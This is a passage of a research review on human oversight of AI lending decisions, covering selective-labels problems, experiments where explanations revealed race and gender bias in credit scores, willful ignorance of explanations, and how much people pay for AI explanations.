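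This can't be the full explanation, because the papers also seem to disagree about which mistakes evaluators corrected. To lower the default rate from 5.2% to 3.1% only by approving good borrowers the AI would have rejected, evaluators would have had to approve about two-thirds more loans than the AI. They much more likely refused borrowers whom the AI would have approved and who would have defaulted. Lu's account of the second paper instead emphasizes that evaluators approved good borrowers who would otherwise have been rejected. Both could be true if evaluators corrected different errors in different situations. Lu's account covers collaboration in general, while the 3.1% applies only to rich information with explanations. A table of wrong approvals and wrong rejections for each of the four situations would resolve this.

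### Finding out whether rejected applicants would have repaid

To count wrong rejections, researchers need to know whether people who never got a loan would have repaid one. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that lenders can observe a default only if they approved the loan and the applicant accepted its terms. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

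A lender eventually learns whether an evaluator was right to approve an applicant the AI recommended rejecting, but not whether she was right to reject one it recommended approving, because that applicant never gets a loan to repay. If an explanation made evaluators reject more of the applicants the AI recommended, there would therefore be many overrides that the lender couldn't check.

The most direct solution is to lend to everyone for a while. Lu, Zhang and Li (2019), in *The Value of Alternative Data in Credit Risk Prediction*, persuaded a Chinese microloan company to do this for a random 40% of its applicants during three weeks in December 2017. The company normally approved 40–45% of applicants, based on their predicted risk, but it lent to all 5,214 people in the sample. The researchers then followed their repayments for 13 months.

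| What happened to the loan | Borrowers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid with every installment on time | 784 | 15% |
| Repaid in full, with at least one late installment | 1,329 | 25% |
| Defaulted | 3,101 | 59% |

The company treated a loan as a default if the borrower hadn't paid it off three months after it was due. The borrowers in the middle row paid late but could still be profitable, because the company charged late fees. An evaluator who rejected them as unreliable would have made a mistake by this definition.

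Because researchers know how every applicant's loan turned out, they can ask evaluators to make hypothetical decisions and then score all of them, including the rejections. They can score the AI's decisions the same way at any cut-off. But collecting this data was expensive, because the loans lost an average of 729 yuan each, about 3.8 million yuan in total. A lender could reduce the cost by approving only a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject.

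The later experiments may not have used these loans, although Lu and Zhang worked on both. The default rates make it doubtful that the 12.8% figure, at least, describes similar applicants. If 59.5% of applicants would default and the company approved 42% of them, it could achieve a default rate of 12.8% only by approving about 90% of the good borrowers and rejecting about 90% of the bad ones. That would be remarkably accurate for a company that had not yet introduced AI. A different lender, a safer group of applicants or a much lower approval rate seems a more likely explanation.

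Most lenders will not approve everyone, so researchers cannot see whether rejected applicants would have repaid. They can ignore those applicants, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites evidence that testing credit algorithms only on approved applicants misrepresents the algorithms' accuracy and fairness for all applicants. Lenders often use "reject inference" instead, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as filling in the missing outcomes, for example by extrapolating from approved applicants.

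Reject inference is less reliable when evaluators have information that isn't in the records. Suppose two applicants look identical in the records, but the evaluator approved one and rejected the other for being evasive on the phone. The researchers use the approved applicant's outcome in place of the rejected applicant's. If the evaluator's judgment was good, the rejected applicant was riskier, so the researchers will count too many wrong rejections and underrate her.

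*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops another approach, which uses differences between evaluators to estimate how some rejected applicants would have repaid. It works best when applications are assigned to evaluators at random, as on the Asian platform that Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) describe in *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*. Suppose a strict evaluator approves 40 of every 100 applicants and 4 default, while a lenient one approves 60 and 10 default. If the lenient evaluator approves everyone the strict one would, the 20 additional borrowers account for 6 defaults, a rate of 30%. The strict evaluator was therefore wrong to reject 14 of those 20 people. The comparison provides no information about the 40 applicants whom both evaluators would reject.

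For applicants like those, researchers may have to accept a range instead of a single figure. Without further assumptions, the number of wrong rejections among the 40 could be anywhere from 0 to 40. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges for comparing algorithms with human decision-makers who know things the records don't show. It can give a single figure only by assuming that approval depends on nothing relevant to repayment beyond the recorded facts, and that every kind of applicant has some chance of approval. The first assumption is hard to defend for evaluators who are valuable to the lender because they notice what the records leave out.

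## Explanations that reveal the use of race and gender

In the microloan experiments, evaluators who saw explanations apparently reduced a gender bias that the AI had picked up from gaming habits. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) studied a starker case, where an explanation could show that the AI had counted a borrower's race and gender against them. Chan tested whether people override a recommendation when they learn it is discriminatory, and whether they want to find out.

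### Two borrowers and one recommendation

People recruited online acted as loan officers for a private American lender. They reviewed pairs of requests for $10,000 from unemployed people who needed money for living expenses. *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that there were 2,512 participants and that the AI put one borrower's default risk below 10% and the other's above 90%. The loans were real, and if Chan drew a participant's response at random, that person's answers alone would determine what the lender did.

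Suppose the AI gives Mark, a white man, a 7% risk of default and Denise, a Black woman, a 93% risk, and recommends approving only Mark's loan. A participant can follow the recommendation or override it by approving both loans.

Chan (2025) described this choice in the trial's final registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, which was updated the day before the planned start. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* instead describes one loan that participants divided between two borrowers. The difference matters because dividing a loan would take money from Mark, while approving both loans costs him nothing but leaves the lender with a second loan that will probably default.

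Chan's registration lists five things that varied at random between participants:

| What varied | Versions |
|---|---|
| Pay | A fixed bonus, or a bonus that depended on repayment |
| How the borrowers visibly differed | Race and gender, or whether their phone number was odd or even |
| Risk score | Shown to everyone, or only to those who asked for it |
| Access to the explanation | Always, never or optional |
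| Content of the explanation | A vague description of how the AI works, the same plus SHAP values for financial facts, or the same plus SHAP values for financial facts, race and gender |

Some people with the optional explanation also got a hint that the AI might use financial factors, and others got a hint that it might use demographics. Chan planned to let about a quarter of participants decline the risk score. Anyone who declined it couldn't tell which borrower was safer, so approving one loan meant picking one of the two at random.

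Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, gives the fixed bonus as $0.50 and the repayment bonus as $1.00. Participants with the fixed bonus lost no money by overriding the AI. If the repayment bonus required every approved loan to be repaid, approving Denise's loan as well would cut a participant's chance of earning it from more than 90% to less than 10%. The participant would then give up at least 80 cents on average to treat the two borrowers equally.

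### What seeing the explanation changed

Participants were more likely to override the AI when its explanation showed that it penalized non-White or female borrowers. Altiorem reports an increase of 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%. This implies that the share of participants who treated the borrowers equally rose from about 18% to 26%, so roughly three in four still followed the AI.

Altiorem doesn't specify the comparison group. If those people saw an explanation covering only financial facts, the 7.4 points measure the effect of mentioning race and gender. If they saw no explanation, the figure also includes any effect of reading one. Either way, it measures the effect of seeing an explanation, not of choosing to see one. People who ask for an explanation may already be more suspicious of the AI, so comparing them with people who decline it could exaggerate the explanation's effect.

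These overrides are hard to see as corrections of a wrong score. Suppose Denise's race and gender together accounted for 8 points of her 93% risk. Someone who subtracted them would still put her risk of default at 85%. If borrowers who default repay nothing, each additional loan to someone with a risk above 90% costs the lender more than $9,000 on average. The loans were interest-free, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, so the lender couldn't profit from either borrower. When Chan calls the AI's recommendation "profit-maximizing", that can only mean that it limited the lender's losses.

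Participants might still have overridden the AI because they stopped believing it was accurate. An AI that considers race could seem crude or badly made, which might make people doubt all its predictions. To test this, Chan paid participants for accurate estimates of future performance. Altiorem reports that controlling for these estimates did not change the explanation's effect. So among people who thought the AI equally accurate, those who learned that it used race and gender overrode it more.

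That makes a general loss of faith in the AI an unlikely reason, but participants may still have changed their beliefs about one borrower. A participant could think the AI is right 85 times in 100 and still suspect that it is wrong about Denise. In Bauer and colleagues' lending game, explanations changed how people judged borrowers but barely changed how accurate they thought the AI was. Asking participants how likely Denise was to repay would separate those who thought she was a better risk than her score suggested from those who thought she was a bad risk but had been treated unfairly.

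Participants may also have guessed what the experiment was about. After reading that an AI penalized a borrower for her race, they could easily work out which answer looked better, and they had no financial reason to avoid it because their bonus was fixed and the money belonged to the lender.

### Overriding an AI because it seems unfair

An experiment outside lending supports the idea that people override an AI when they think it is unfair. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022), 600 lay people judged from short biographies whether someone was a professor or a teacher. Everyone received the same kind of AI recommendations, which tended to label men as professors and women as teachers. One group saw no explanation, another saw highlighted words related to the job, and a third saw highlighted words related to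 gender.

People who saw the gendered words rated the AI's fairness at 2.54 out of 5, compared with 3.53 for those who saw the job-related words. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that they also overrode the AI more, by 4.5 percentage points. Among people who saw explanations, those who gave the AI the lowest fairness rating overrode 52% of its recommendations, while those who gave it the highest overrode 31%. This doesn't prove that perceived unfairness caused the overrides, since people who disagree with an AI for other reasons may also call it unfair. But people were randomly assigned to the explanations, and those who saw the gendered words did override more.

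The extra overrides didn't make the decisions more accurate. Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 58.0% with gendered words and 56.9% with job-related words, and the differences could easily be due to chance. People who saw gendered words rejected more of the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

Yet the mistakes fell more evenly on men and women. Without explanations, people wrongly labeled 41.3% of the female professors as teachers but only 21.9% of the male ones. When explanations showed gendered words, that gap shrank from 19.3 points to 9.7. Schoeffer and colleagues stress that the gap shrank because the errors shifted, and that people got no better at spotting them. The same could happen in lending. If an AI wrongly rejects many women, staff who distrust its rejections of women will approve more women who would repay, but also more who would default.

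The AI in this experiment made the same recommendations in both explanation groups, but people who saw only job-related words thought it was much fairer. In Chan's experiment, too, some people saw an explanation that listed only financial facts. A lender could use such an explanation to make a discriminatory AI look harmless without changing its scores.

### When people notice the bias and follow it anyway

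Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) got a result that seems to contradict Chan's. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, they asked 350 lay participants to read profiles of people who had borrowed through the website Prosper and judge whether each would repay on time or late. The researchers deliberately trained the AI to be biased. In each set of ten applicants, it predicted that three of the five men but only two of the five women would repay on time.

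American law doesn't allow lenders to consider gender, so the Prosper records didn't include it. Goyal and colleagues assigned each borrower a made-up gender and made women more likely to be late payers. Some participants saw the applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university, which could be a women's college. With the university, the AI could disadvantage women without using gender directly.

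Participants judged one set of applicants, learned that the AI favored men, and then judged another set. Some had explanations throughout, in the form of bars for each fact, while others had none. These were the main effects:

| What changed | Recognized unfairness | Accepted women |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations added, gender visible | More | Less often |
| Explanations added, university visible | No clear change | Less often |
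| People with explanations learned of the bias, gender visible | No clear change | More often |
| People with explanations learned of the bias and which colleges were linked to women | More | More often |

Surprisingly, the first row shows that people who saw explanations accepted fewer women than people who didn't. They did so even though they could see a bar counting against an applicant for being a woman, and were more likely to call the AI unfair. One participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

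Telling people about the bias mostly undid this damage. Goyal and colleagues found no significant difference in decisions between participants who had both the explanations and the warning and participants who had neither. A lender that adds explanations and warns its staff about bias may therefore get about the same decisions as if it had done neither. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, found a more encouraging result. The 48 people in their parole task showed less bias when they had an AI and a chart of its ethnic bias than when they decided alone.

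Chan's participants may have reacted differently because they decided who would get money, whereas Goyal and colleagues' participants predicted who would repay on time. Gender helped predict repayment in Goyal's data, and explanations made those participants' predictions more accurate. Someone can believe that women in a set of records paid late more often, predict accordingly, and still object to refusing a woman a loan for that reason. Green and Chen's experiment with imaginary government loans had already shown that people's predictions and decisions can change in different ways.

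Chan's participants also saw two borrowers side by side and could treat them equally without taking anything from the safer one. Goyal and colleagues' participants judged one applicant at a time and, to object, had to say that the AI was wrong about her. The researchers counted "neutral" answers as agreement with the AI, so they recorded some mild objections as reliance.

The university results may be more relevant to actual lenders. American law prohibits lenders from using gender, so their explanations are unlikely to show a bar labeled "female". They might instead show a fact related to gender or race, and people who saw such a fact became less willing to accept women and did not recognize the bias. A professional who did see race listed in an explanation would have to consider whether her employer was breaking the law, as well as whether the score was fair.

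### Who wanted to see the explanation

About 80% of Chan's participants chose to see the risk score when given the option, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. Participants needed the score to deliberately pick the borrower more likely to repay, while the explanation took longer to read and came after they already had a recommendation. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily show that people were afraid of what the explanation might reveal.

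The comparison between the two pay schemes is more informative because Chan assigned them at random. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to ask for the risk score but less likely to ask for the explanation. Altiorem reports that their rate of avoiding the explanation was 8.8 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 19.5%, which implies that about 54% of them skipped it, compared with about 45% of participants with fixed pay. About half of all participants would then have looked at the explanation, slightly more than the 45% the institute reports, perhaps because the two summaries cover different versions of the paper or different groups.

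Chan interprets the avoidance as willful ignorance, which means deliberately avoiding information because it would make a selfish choice uncomfortable. Suppose a participant named Paul will earn $1.00 if the approved loan is repaid. If he learns that Denise's race raised her score, he must either risk his bonus by approving both loans or knowingly benefit from discrimination. If he doesn't look, he can approve only Mark's loan and assume the scores had a sound financial basis.

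Economists have studied this behavior with a game that Dana, Weber and Kuang introduced in 2007. One person chooses between two options, knowing which pays them more but not which is better for a stranger. They can find out for free before choosing. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a review of such experiments with 6,531 participants, found that 40% of people don't look when given the choice, and that altruistic choices are then 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone receives the information.

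### The test with demographics removed

If Paul avoids explanations because they might reveal discrimination, he should have no reason to avoid them when there is none to reveal. Chan tested this by replacing the borrowers' race and gender with odd or even phone numbers for some participants. In a condition that drew attention to checking the AI for fairness, avoidance had differed by about 10 percentage points between the two pay schemes. With the phone numbers, that difference almost vanished, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. Chan reports that it also shrank when the explanation was framed as purely financial.

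Being in a hurry or concentrating on the risk score cannot alone explain why people paid on repayment skipped the explanation more. If it did, they should have skipped it more with phone numbers too, and they did not.

But the gap could also have closed because people with fixed pay lost interest. They could treat the borrowers equally without losing money, so an explanation was useful to them only if it might reveal discrimination. People paid on repayment may have intended to follow the AI whatever the explanation showed. *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (Exley and Kessler, 2021) makes this point about earlier experiments, in which selfish people may have skipped information because they had no use for it rather than to protect their conscience.

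The table uses invented rates for the phone-number condition to show how both accounts could produce the same result.

| Share who skip the explanation | Race and gender visible | Phone numbers instead |
|---|---|---|
| Willful ignorance, fixed pay | 45% | 45% |
| Willful ignorance, paid on repayment | 54% | 45% |
| No use for it, fixed pay | 45% | 54% |
| No use for it, paid on repayment | 54% | 54% |

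Both accounts can explain why a 9-point gap disappears. Under willful ignorance, people whose pay depends on repayment become more willing to look, while under the other account, people with fixed pay become less willing. The change in the gap alone can't show which account is right, but the separate rates for each pay scheme could.

Most avoidance also had little to do with the bonus. If 45% of people skipped the explanation with fixed pay and 54% did so when paid on repayment, the bonus accounts for only about a sixth of the avoidance in the second group. Exley and Kessler found something similar when they changed the classic game so that the person choosing divided money between two strangers and had nothing to gain. In four studies with 4,626 people, 66% to 81% of the avoidance remained, which they attribute to causes such as laziness, inattention, confusion and not wanting bad news.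 The journal version, *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (2023), has 6,421 subjects and also finds that concern about one's image plays a smaller role than expected.

Exley and Kessler found that requiring an active choice in their game reduced avoidance through inattention. Chan's yes-or-no choice should do the same, but many people may still have skipped the explanation just to finish sooner.

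The bonus may have affected few loans by leading people to avoid explanations. Suppose an explanation would have revealed the use of race and gender, and the additional 8.8% of people who skipped it would have responded like everyone else. Their avoidance would then reduce overrides by 8.8% of 7.4 points, or about 0.7 points. The true figure could be higher if willful ignorance explains the avoidance, because the people who avoid the explanation may be the ones it would affect most. The maximum is 8.8 points, if all of them would have overridden the AI.

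On the same assumption, avoidance among people paid on repayment would reduce overrides by about 4 points in total. A lender that wanted its staff to notice discrimination would therefore do better to show everyone the explanation than to change how it pays them. Better still, it could test the AI for discrimination directly, so that detection didn't depend on loan officers' curiosity.

Chan's second experiment removed fairness from the task and measured how much people would pay for an explanation, so its results concern people avoiding explanations for reasons other than fairness.

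### Penalties from other participants

Chan also let participants punish someone else who had made a selfish lending decision. Under the registered design, they could give up 1 cent for each $1 they took from the other person's bonus, up to the full $10. They made this choice for cases where the other person knew that the AI considered race, didn't know, or could have found out but chose not to.

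According to Altiorem, participants took away an average of 13.3% of earnings from people who had accepted a biased recommendation and whose pay depended on repayment. The penalty was 51.0% higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender affected the score. On a $10 bonus, a 13.3% penalty takes away $1.33 and costs the punisher little more than a cent. The penalties are therefore good evidence that participants disapproved, but not that they would sacrifice much to punish others.

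It also matters who is being compared in the 51% figure. In *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?*, Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014) let observers punish people who had divided money with a stranger. When the result was unfair, observers punished people who had chosen not to know the consequences less than people who had known, but when the result was fair, they punished the willfully ignorant more. So ignorance reduced the blame for a bad outcome, though observers also disliked it in itself.

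Altiorem doesn't make clear whether the figure means that Chan's participants punished willful ignorance more than knowing discrimination or more than unavoidable ignorance. The first result would reverse Bartling and colleagues' finding for unfair outcomes, while the second would agree with it. The difference affects how to interpret the avoidance, because if people expect harsher treatment for not looking, staying ignorant wouldn't protect them from others. They would have to be protecting their self-image or misjudging how others would react.

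Each participant considered all three situations, which may have exaggerated the differences between them. Seeing "didn't know" next to "chose not to know" gives people an obvious reason to punish the two differently, even if they wouldn't otherwise have thought of the distinction.

### Professionals who knew that the AI discriminated

Professionals in a European Commission experiment followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one, even though the researchers had told them about the discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. About half made lending decisions and the rest hiring decisions.

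The borrowers were members of the public who had played a trust game. Each received a loan of 100 units, worth €4.30, which an imaginary project turned into 300. They could then repay anything from 0 to 300. The banking professionals saw 12 pairs of these borrowers and chose one from each pair. The researchers paid each professional whatever one of their chosen borrowers had repaid, so, like Chan's participants with the repayment bonus, the professionals earned more by picking borrowers who repaid more.

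Some participants decided alone, and others had help from one of two AIs. The fair AI used a borrower's age, education, income and interview score. The other, which the researchers call generic, also used gender and nationality, and favored men and Germans.

Gaudeul and colleagues told one group of participants that the generic AI included nationality and gender in its grades and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They told the other group that the fair AI minimized the influence of nationality and gender and that relying on it would ensure that they didn't discriminate. Both groups also saw a table of which characteristics their AI graded higher and, for each borrower, a separate grade for each characteristic. With the generic AI, the screen might show two pluses next to "male" and two minuses next to "female".

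None of this made professionals less likely to follow the generic AI. The AI's advice also affected whom they chose. Without an AI, they favored women over men. With the fair AI, they favored neither, and with the generic AI, they favored men and disfavored Italians.

Professionals relied on the two AIs equally, but they hardly followed either. Even when one applicant's overall grade was 2 points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for someone picking at random. There was little reliance for the warning to reduce, so the study could have missed a reaction that would have been clear among people who followed the AI more.

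Professionals with an AI earned no more than those without one, although most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. They therefore gave up money by overriding the AI, but not specifically to avoid discrimination.

Several differences from Chan's experiment could explain why Chan's participants responded to discrimination and these professionals didn't:

| | Chan | Gaudeul and colleagues |
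|---|---|---|
| Participants | People recruited online | Banking and human resources professionals |
| How they learned about discrimination | An explanation of the score | A warning beforehand and grades for each fact |
| Pay | Fixed or tied to repayment | Tied to the chosen applicant's performance |
| What an override meant | Approving both borrowers | Choosing the other applicant |
| Result | 7.4 points more overrides when the explanation revealed race and gender | No more overrides of the discriminatory AI than of the fair one |

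The consequences of overriding the AI may matter most. Chan's participants could respond to discrimination by approving both borrowers, but the professionals had to reject one applicant from every pair, and the applicant with the lower grade often also had a worse income or interview score. Choosing that applicant to compensate for the AI's bias would have felt like replacing one unfair decision with another.

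The researchers also compared two different AIs, not the same AI with and without an explanation. Everyone who used the generic AI received the warning and the grades, so the experiment can't show whether professionals would have followed it even more without them. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that one of these might have made professionals follow the AI more, and the other less.

In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants described their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. The European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight to limit risks to fundamental rights, but the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that oversight by individuals is not enough to prevent discrimination. An employer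 that expects its staff to override a discriminatory score would at least have to tell them they may, and make sure they don't lose their bonus for doing so.

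## What people will pay for an explanation

Some of Chan's participants may have skipped explanations because they didn't want to learn that the AI's recommendation was discriminatory. Chan's second experiment removed that possible motive by asking participants only to guess whether a past borrower had repaid. Before guessing, they could buy an explanation of the AI's assessment. When they learned something that made the explanation more useful, they offered about a quarter less for it.

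### A two-year gap in employment

The AI had labeled the applicant a high default risk. The applicant had spent two years out of work, which might have been the reason for the label. The explanation was a single line naming the main fact behind the label, so buying it would show whether unemployment was the main reason.

In the registration for *Value of AI Explanations*, Chan (2025) planned to recruit 1,000 people and ask each of them twice how much they would pay for an explanation. Between the two bids, everyone would learn from a free note that the applicant hadn't been fired but had spent two years earning a professional certificate.

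The AI had learned from records in which a gap usually meant that someone had lost a job. The note therefore gave participants good reason to think the label was too harsh if the gap had caused it, but little reason to doubt the label if it came from something else, such as heavy debts. Participants needed the explanation to find out what had caused the label.

After reading the note, participants lowered their bids by 25.6%, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. Bids rose only when a short tutorial had explained the two cases, and the increase was 23.7%.

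### How the bidding worked

Chan used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, which gives people a reason to state exactly what something is worth to them. A participant names the most she would pay for the explanation, and a computer then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her bid, she buys the explanation and pays that price rather than her bid. If the price is higher, she keeps her money and doesn't get the explanation.

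Suppose an explanation is worth 10 cents to Ruth. If she bids 15 cents and the price is 12, she pays 2 cents more than it is worth to her. If she bids 6 cents and the price is 8, she misses a chance to gain 2 cents. Bidding 10 cents avoids both mistakes. Bidding low won't reduce the price, because her bid affects only whether she buys.

Not everyone understands this. Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, ran a simple experiment in which they already knew what participants should want, but the bids didn't match because some people had misunderstood the rules. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, broadly replicated the result. One theory is that people think they will have to pay their own bid, which would give them good reason to bid too little. That could make all the bids in Chan's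 study too low, but it doesn't easily explain why they fell without the tutorial and rose with it.

### What the explanation was worth

As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the gap caused the label. If it did, and the gap was harmless, the applicant's default risk is 10%. Otherwise the risk is 60%. Ruth earns $1 for a correct guess.

| What Ruth knows | Right without the explanation | Right with the explanation | What it is worth to her |
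|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI's label | 60% | 60% | 0 cents |
| The label and the note | 65% | 75% | 10 cents |

Without the note, Ruth has no reason to think the gap was harmless. The risk of default is 60% whatever the explanation is, so she guesses "defaulted" either way and gains nothing by buying the explanation.

With the note but no explanation, the risk is the average of 10% and 60%, or 35%, so she guesses "repaid" and is right 65% of the time. If she also has the explanation, she can guess "repaid" when the gap caused the label and be right 90% of the time. When the gap didn't cause it, she can guess "defaulted" and be right 60% of the time. Her average accuracy with the explanation is therefore 75%.

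The note is also worth more with the explanation. It raises her accuracy by 5 points on its own, from 60% to 65%, but by 15 points if she already has the explanation. Economists call two pieces of information complements when each makes the other more valuable. *When are signals complements or substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2013) uses a stricter definition, under which this has to hold for every decision someone might use the information for. The decision matters a lot here, because a lender that breaks even at a default risk of 5% would reject this applicant whether the risk was 10% or 60%, so it would have no use for the explanation even with the note.

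### Thinking through each possible answer

To see that the explanation is worth buying, Ruth has to imagine both possible answers beforehand and work out what she would guess after each. Chan attributes the low bids to a failure to do this, called a failure of contingent reasoning. Ruth might read the note, conclude that the applicant is probably fine, and stop there, without considering that the AI may have had some other reason and that learning this would change her guess.

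Niederle and Vespa (2023), in *Cognitive Limitations*, describe the same kind of mistake in a voting experiment. A computer draws a ball from a jar of seven red and three blue balls, and a committee of three wins a prize if its majority names the right color. The participant votes alongside two programs, one that always votes red and one that knows the color and votes for it. The participant's vote matters only when the programs disagree, which happens only when the ball is blue, so the participant should always vote blue. Only about 15% of participants did. The share was 54% when the instructions stated that their vote would count only if the programs disagreed.

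Nearly 40% of participants could solve the problem once someone pointed them to the case that mattered. Niederle and Vespa use the term only for people like these, who choose well with such help and badly without it. Another 46% still voted wrongly with the help, so they must have had some further difficulty.

Uncertainty seems to be part of what makes this hard. In another task, a participant makes an offer for a company that is equally likely to be worth 20 or 120 to its owner, and is worth 50% more than that to the participant. The owner accepts any offer that covers the company's value to them. An offer of 120 gains 60 if the company is worth 120 to the owner but loses 90 if it is worth 20, so offering 20 is better on average. Many people offer 120 because they think only about the more valuable company. Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*,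 changed the task so that there were two companies, one of each value, and both received the same offer. The share of people who chose well more than doubled.

A similar change to Chan's experiment would be a good test of whether uncertainty is the problem. Participants could judge two applicants with harmless gaps. They would know that the gap had caused one applicant's label and something else had caused the other's, but not which was which. If uncertainty is the problem, they should bid more for the explanations than people who judge a single applicant.

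*Limited Belief Propagation and Contingent Thinking* (Ellis and Spiegler, 2026) presents a theory in which people draw fewer conclusions from facts they only imagine than from facts they have in front of them. Under this theory, Ruth would undervalue the explanation when she bids but use it sensibly once she has it. That fits Chan's finding that the explanations people undervalued improved their accuracy. The bidding method allows a fair test of this, because when two people make the same bid, only the randomly drawn price determines which of them gets the explanation.

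### Other reasons for the lower bids

People probably offered some of the money out of curiosity rather than to be more accurate. In *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues ran five experiments with 2,361 people and found that they wanted answers that couldn't help them decide anything, such as the solution to a riddle. They wanted an answer more when the question had come up recently. Chan's participants always made their second bid after the note, so they may have become less curious about the AI's reasons by then.

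Chan planned for this by giving half the participants the explanation only after they had made their guess, too late to use it. *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026) measures curiosity in a similar way, by what people will pay for information when they have no chance of admission. With the invented numbers, and a participant whose curiosity is worth 4 cents throughout, the bids should be:

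| When the buyer sees the explanation | Bid before the note | Bid after the note |
|---|---|---|
| Before guessing | 4 cents | 14 cents |
| After guessing | 4 cents | 4 cents |

If curiosity faded, bids would fall both among people who could still use the explanation and among people who couldn't. The difference between the two groups' changes therefore matters more than the overall drop of 25.6%.

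The tutorial group also bid twice and in the same order, so fading curiosity can't explain why their bids rose. If both groups started at an average of 10 cents, those without the tutorial would have finished at about 7.4 cents and those with it at about 12.4. But the tutorial may have worked partly as a hint that the researchers considered explanations valuable. A hint should also have raised bids among people who would see the explanation too late to use it, while teaching the logic should have raised bids only among those who could use it.

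People may also have felt that the note had told them enough, which is sometimes true. In *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (2023) had people guess whether a jar contained mostly red or mostly blue balls. Someone who had already seen three red balls and one blue for free would need at least three more draws before their guess could change, so buying only one or two would waste money.

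Ruth isn't in that position, since a single line could change her guess. But she would be close to it if the note, which was only about the gap, convinced her that the gap had caused the label.

| How likely Ruth thinks it is that the gap caused the label | Expects to be right without the explanation | Expects to be right with it | What it is worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 75% | 10 cents |
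| 80% | 80% | 84% | 4 cents |
| 90% | 85% | 87% | 2 cents |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 0 cents |

Suppose Ruth first bid 5 cents because she thought she could tell whether the AI's reason was silly. If the note then made her 90% sure she knew the reason, she could sensibly lower her bid to 2 cents, having thought through both answers and judged one unlikely. Researchers could learn how common this was by asking participants, before and after the note, how likely the gap was to be the cause.

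Another possibility is that people imagined both answers but misjudged what they would learn from them. Ambuehl and Li (2018), in *Belief updating and the demand for information*, found that people undervalue high-quality information, mainly because they don't adjust their beliefs correctly. If Ruth expects learning about the gap to lower her risk estimate only from 60% to 55%, she would still guess "defaulted" and see no point in paying. That could explain why her bid didn't rise, but a drop in her bid would need a further cause, such as fading curiosity.

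Difficulty with contingent reasoning is still the most natural account of the difference the tutorial made, because the tutorial covered the step that people are supposed to have missed. The fall in bids among people who didn't get the tutorial is harder to interpret. Someone who completely failed to see the connection between the note and the explanation should have kept the same bid, so the 25.6% fall probably also reflects weaker curiosity or a feeling of being well enough informed. The experiment also used only one applicant, and people might see more easily why an explanation matters in another case.

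### Demand as a measure of usefulness

Researchers sometimes treat how much people will pay for an explanation, or how often they ask for one, as evidence of how useful it is. In Chan's experiment, demand fell when the explanation became more useful, so a researcher who relied on the bids would have wrongly concluded that it had become less useful.

High bids can also overstate what information is worth. The loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment offered several times what a simplified score was worth to them. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), people offered an average of 1.774 game coins for an AI's financial advice with an explanation and 1.005 without one. This shows that explanations can help sell advice, but people might also pay more for bad advice that sounds well reasoned.

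Willingness to pay can also reflect what people think they are owed. *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022) surveyed rejected job seekers, who strongly wanted to know why they had been turned down, but only 25% said they would pay more than 20 Australian dollars to find out. One called a reply a "courtesy", which people may refuse to pay for even when they want it very much.

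Reading an explanation takes time and attention, even when the explanation is free. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants often didn't read the AI's explanations in detail. A lender that puts explanations behind a button and counts the clicks could therefore wrongly conclude that they are useless. Its loan officers may not click because they are busy or haven't realized how they could use an explanation together with what an applicant told them.

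Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, recommend measuring how much better people decide with an explanation than without one. They add that an explanation with little value by itself can still help people use their private information, as in Ruth's case. In their reanalysis of an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, highlighting the words that mattered to the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7. A lender might therefore want to test a meaningless explanation too.

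Even a randomized test can miss the benefit of an explanation if it averages over all applications. Suppose an explanation adds 10 points to a loan officer's accuracy when the officer knows something relevant that the AI doesn't, and nothing otherwise. If that happens on one application in five, the average gain is only 2 points, and detecting it would take roughly 25 times as many decisions as detecting a gain of 10. A lender could avoid this by having officers record what they know about each applicant before they see any explanation, then separately analyzing the applications where they knew something relevant that the AI didn't.
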